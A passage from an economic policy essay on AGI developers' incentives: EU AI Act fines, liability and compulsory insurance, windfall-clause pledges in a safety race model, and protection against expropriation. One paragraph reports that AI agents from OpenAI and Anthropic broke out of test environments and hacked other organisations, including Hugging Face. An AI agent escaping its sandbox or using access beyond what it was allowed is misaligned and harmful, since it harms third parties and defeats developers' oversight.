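| Taxes or pledges take 20% of the gain | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50% chance of expropriation | 80% | 20% |
| Regulation makes development ten times as expensive | over 100% | 100% |
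| Subsidy of $100 billion | 36% | 9% |

An ordinary profits tax raises the break-even chance less than the table suggests, because a company can deduct its costs. If a government refunded losses at the same rate as it taxed gains, the break-even chance wouldn't change. But a developer that fails may never earn a profit from which to deduct the trillion it spent.

### Fines and delays

The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. If Anthropic sold $17 billion every quarter, as it did in the third quarter, the limit would be about $2 billion, less than the company spends on compute in three weeks. The Act counts sales from the preceding financial year, so the limit is lower for a company that is growing quickly. If the European Commission fined Anthropic in December 2026, the limit would be about $140 million, based on its 2025 revenue.

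The Commission may soon use these powers. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that it could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. During the summer, agents from both companies had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Act exempts research, but the Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal work. Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers that work, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

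A delayed release could cost a developer much more than a fine. A 10% chance of receiving $10 trillion is worth $1 trillion on average, and a year's delay reduces that value by $91 billion, about 45 times the yearly fine. A regulator that can hold up a release therefore has far more influence than one that can only impose fines of this size. Delaying one company by three months could also eliminate a lead as long as GPT-5's, whereas a rule that delays every developer equally leaves the leader in front.

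### Why liability is weak against the largest harms

Companies usually have three reasons to make safe products: customers want them, courts award damages to people who get hurt, and regulators set standards. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued that all three may be too weak for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. Many victims may not be customers, like a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes, so a company can harm them without losing their business.

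Liability would make companies bear the full cost of the harm they cause if they could always pay for it, but a court can't collect more than a company has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value in June 2026, has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $10 billion. A safety measure that halved the risk would be worth $50 billion to the world and $5 billion to the owners. If it cost $8 billion, a company that cared only about its owners' money would not buy it.

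Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. A company that couldn't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure voluntarily. If the law makes it buy cover, it pays for part of the expected harm every year through its premium, which it can lower by reducing the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites research on environmental damage which found that companies unable to pay for accidents took less care, and that compulsory insurance could help.

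The difficulty is that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion for one company, by Trout's estimate. In the example, halving the risk would reduce the premium on that much cover by only $100 million a year. In 2025 Trout wasn't sure that OpenAI or Anthropic could survive a $20 billion claim. Anthropic now has more than six times that amount in cash and short-term investments, so it can pay for any accident that an insurer could cover, though not for the disaster in the example.

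Trout agrees that insurance would do little to fix this problem for the largest developers, but expects it to help in other ways. An insurer could pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund because its rivals would benefit too, much as car insurers jointly fund research and crash ratings. An insurer would also make its own estimate of the danger, which might be less optimistic than a founder's. But a company may take less care once an insurer pays for its accidents.

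Trout's preferred law would cover only catastrophes, which existing insurance policies mostly exclude. It would encourage the major developers to form a specialised, jointly owned insurer. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to insist on inspections. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea. Nobody could sell useful insurance against human extinction, so Tan proposed a deposit that a developer could forfeit before any disaster happened.

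### Promising to give away a windfall

A developer can also commit in advance to giving away part of its gain. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a contract in which AI companies would promise to donate part of any profit that was enormous compared with the world economy. The table shows the paper's illustrative rates, which work like tax brackets. The thresholds are converted to dollars using world output in 2026.

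| Part of yearly profit | Share of world output | Donated |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $124 billion | Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| $124 billion to $1.24 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| $1.24 trillion to $12.4 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above $12.4 trillion | Over 10% | 50% |

These rates would hardly affect the decision to invest. In the example, AGI is worth $5 trillion a year, so a developer that kept a fifth of it would make $1 trillion and donate about $9 billion. The chance of success it needs to break even would rise from 10% to 10.1%. Even a developer that kept the entire $5 trillion would donate only about 15% of it.

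O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons why a company might sign. The promise could win over customers and help with hiring, since many AI researchers seem to prefer socially responsible employers. It could also make governments less inclined to impose punitive taxes or seize the company. O'Keefe and colleagues think American law would permit the promise, because courts judge a donation by its expected cost when the company commits to it.

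That cost is low when a windfall is unlikely and far away. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) considered a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it succeeded, it would owe $488 billion a year. They put the present cost of the promise at $649 million, though their inputs give about $1 billion. The promise would cost about $330 billion for a company with a 10% chance of owing the same amount each year, starting in five years. For a developer that expects AGI soon, signing now therefore costs more than it would have earlier.

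The two papers are mainly about spreading wealth, but a pledge might also make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each company chooses a safety level, z, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a company down, so its score in the race is its ability minus z, and the highest score wins. A disaster destroys the prize for everyone.

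Let g be the leader's advantage in ability, and let e measure how bad it is to lose to a rival, where 1 is as bad as a disaster. The company in second place can overtake by making its system slightly more than g less safe than the leader's. That would be worth about z − g to it, compared with (1 − e) × z if it accepts defeat. The leader is secure only if accepting defeat is at least as good, so the safest it can afford to be is

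z = g ÷ e

With a lead of 0.1 and an e of 0.5, the leader's system has only a 20% chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner must donate part of the prize to causes that every company values, with each donated dollar worth 80% as much to them as a dollar kept, then losing is less bad because the loser also values the donation. The second company therefore has less reason to neglect safety, so the leader can be more careful.

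| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Value to the winner | Value to the loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 36% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 83% | 100% | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Both companies do best with the largest pledge to donate winnings because they gain so much from avoiding disaster. Bova and colleagues find that in a moderately dangerous race, when neither company yet knows who is ahead, even pledging the whole prize is worthwhile if the companies value donated money at least 60% as much as money they keep. In a more dangerous race, it is worthwhile even if they value donations less. The pledge would take effect only if every company signed, so none would fall behind by signing first. Once the companies knew who was ahead, they would usually still prefer the pledge to having none, though the leader might want to negotiate a smaller one.

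But the argument depends on the companies caring about the causes. If donations are worth nothing to them, a pledge reduces the value of winning and losing in the same proportion, and the race is as dangerous as before. Shareholders who care only about money would also object to the last row of the table, where the winner is certain to keep 17% of the prize instead of having a 20% chance at all of it. A promise to pay the losing companies would work better with these shareholders.

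O'Keefe and colleagues' pledge rates are low enough that a company might accept them, but far below the 83% that removes the danger in this example. A winner might also avoid paying through accounting tricks, or become powerful enough to ignore the contract. OpenAI's original cap on investors' returns was a similar promise, and it lasted about six years.

### Protecting AGI companies from expropriation

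Law can also make AGI more attractive to investors. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI, with shares that people and governments around the world can buy. The host government would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing dangerous products. It would also promise not to nationalise them or single them out for punitive taxes.

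Investors have reason to want that promise, because AGI companies could make enormous profits while employing few people, and voters might blame them for mass unemployment. Defence contractors protect themselves partly by spreading factories across politically important districts, which an AI company can't do as easily. Bostrom suggests spreading ownership instead, so that influential people in many countries would lose money if a government seized the company.

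The protection could be worth as much as a very large subsidy. If it lowers the chance of expropriation from 50% to 10%, the developer that keeps 20% of the gain needs an 11% chance of success instead of 20%. A government would have to pay $444 billion of the $1 trillion cost to get the same result with a subsidy.

Such a promise is hard to make believable, though, because a government has more to gain from breaking it as AGI becomes more valuable. Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries, and a system that would shut down the company's computers unless enough foreign governments kept sending approval. A host government worried about national security would probably resist the shutdown system.

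The effect on safety depends on how many companies receive the protection. If several do, each has more to gain from racing. In another version of the plan, the government backs a single company with subsidies and tax breaks and restricts its competitors' access to chips. That company could slow down, but it would be a government-backed monopoly. Bostrom doesn't choose between the versions. He expects foreign rivals to race a little less hard if they own shares in the leader, but not to give up their own projects.

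Subsidies have an advantage over promises about future taxes, because the developer receives the money whether or not it succeeds. A government could pay the developer in the example $100 billion now and take a tenth of its $10 trillion if AGI arrived, and the developer would still need a 10% chance of success to break even. This would give the public a stake in success without weakening the developer's incentive to invest.

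Government purchasing also adds to R, the income earned along the way, but it gives the government a lot of control over the seller. Bostrom points to American defence contractors, which are mostly private but sell mainly to the government. It can place inspectors in their plants, restrict what they tell foreigners and require them to fill its orders first. A developer that depended on such contracts would have a steadier income but less freedom to decide what to do with AGI.

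### Technologies that companies didn't build

Many people doubt that any law could hold back a technology this valuable. According to an essay on Verfassungsblog, proposals to contain advanced AI have received little attention, often because people expect military and economic competition to defeat them. The research group AI Impacts has looked for counterexamples in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because it would harm others.

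Nuclear power is the best-known example. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that the countries that resisted it lost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, along with thousands of lives. Another AI Impacts report, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, puts the financial cost in some countries at tens of billions of dollars a year. Italy banned nuclear plants, while the United States regulated them so heavily that construction became about ten times as expensive. Because companies built fewer plants, they also learned less about how to build them cheaply.

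American utilities had little profit to give up, because regulation had already removed most of it. Similar rules could remove most of the profit from AGI. If development cost ten times as much, the developer that keeps 20% would have to be certain of success to break even. But AI developers could move more easily than utilities, because a company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another, while a power plant has to be fairly near its customers.

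Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier. AI Impacts values the lost time at billions or trillions of dollars. Drug companies would have gained much less, because demand wasn't changing quickly enough for a month's delay to affect their sales much. Medical ethics boards were also an obstacle. They tend to refuse trials because they get the blame if one goes badly and little credit if it goes well. No comparable board can veto an AI training run, and the White House accord doesn't create one.

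In both of these cases, most of the resistance came from governments or ethics boards. Genetically modified wheat is a clearer example of a company giving up a technology. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a wheat that could survive its weedkiller, after farmers worried that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse their crops. The expected profit was fairly small, and Monsanto said the wheat was less attractive than its other projects. It kept selling modified maize and soya, which were already very profitable. AI developers are closer to Monsanto's position with maize, since customers are buying as much as the developers can supply.

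The largest sums in AI Impacts' study are for geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It could bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. But a company can't charge everyone on Earth for cooler weather, so s is close to zero, and we wouldn't expect private companies to have pursued it.

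AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt its cases is that nobody knows who could have captured the value, so the actual incentive to build the technologies may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic took in $27 billion in a single quarter. The cases show that people don't always build technologies that are valuable to society, but they are much weaker evidence that companies will turn down very large profits.

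They are better evidence that public opinion can lead to laws that remove the profit. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Chernobyl and Fukushima, and an AI accident could have a similar effect. Many Americans are already wary. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of them said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

Enforcement would be harder than it was for nuclear power, because inspectors can recognise a half-built reactor, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. A single powerful system might also be enough to cause a catastrophe, so slowing most developers might not help if one carried on. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that, as AI chips spread through smuggling and ordinary sales, governments may become unable to rule out large untracked stocks. Strict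 rules would then raise costs mainly for the companies that obeyed them.
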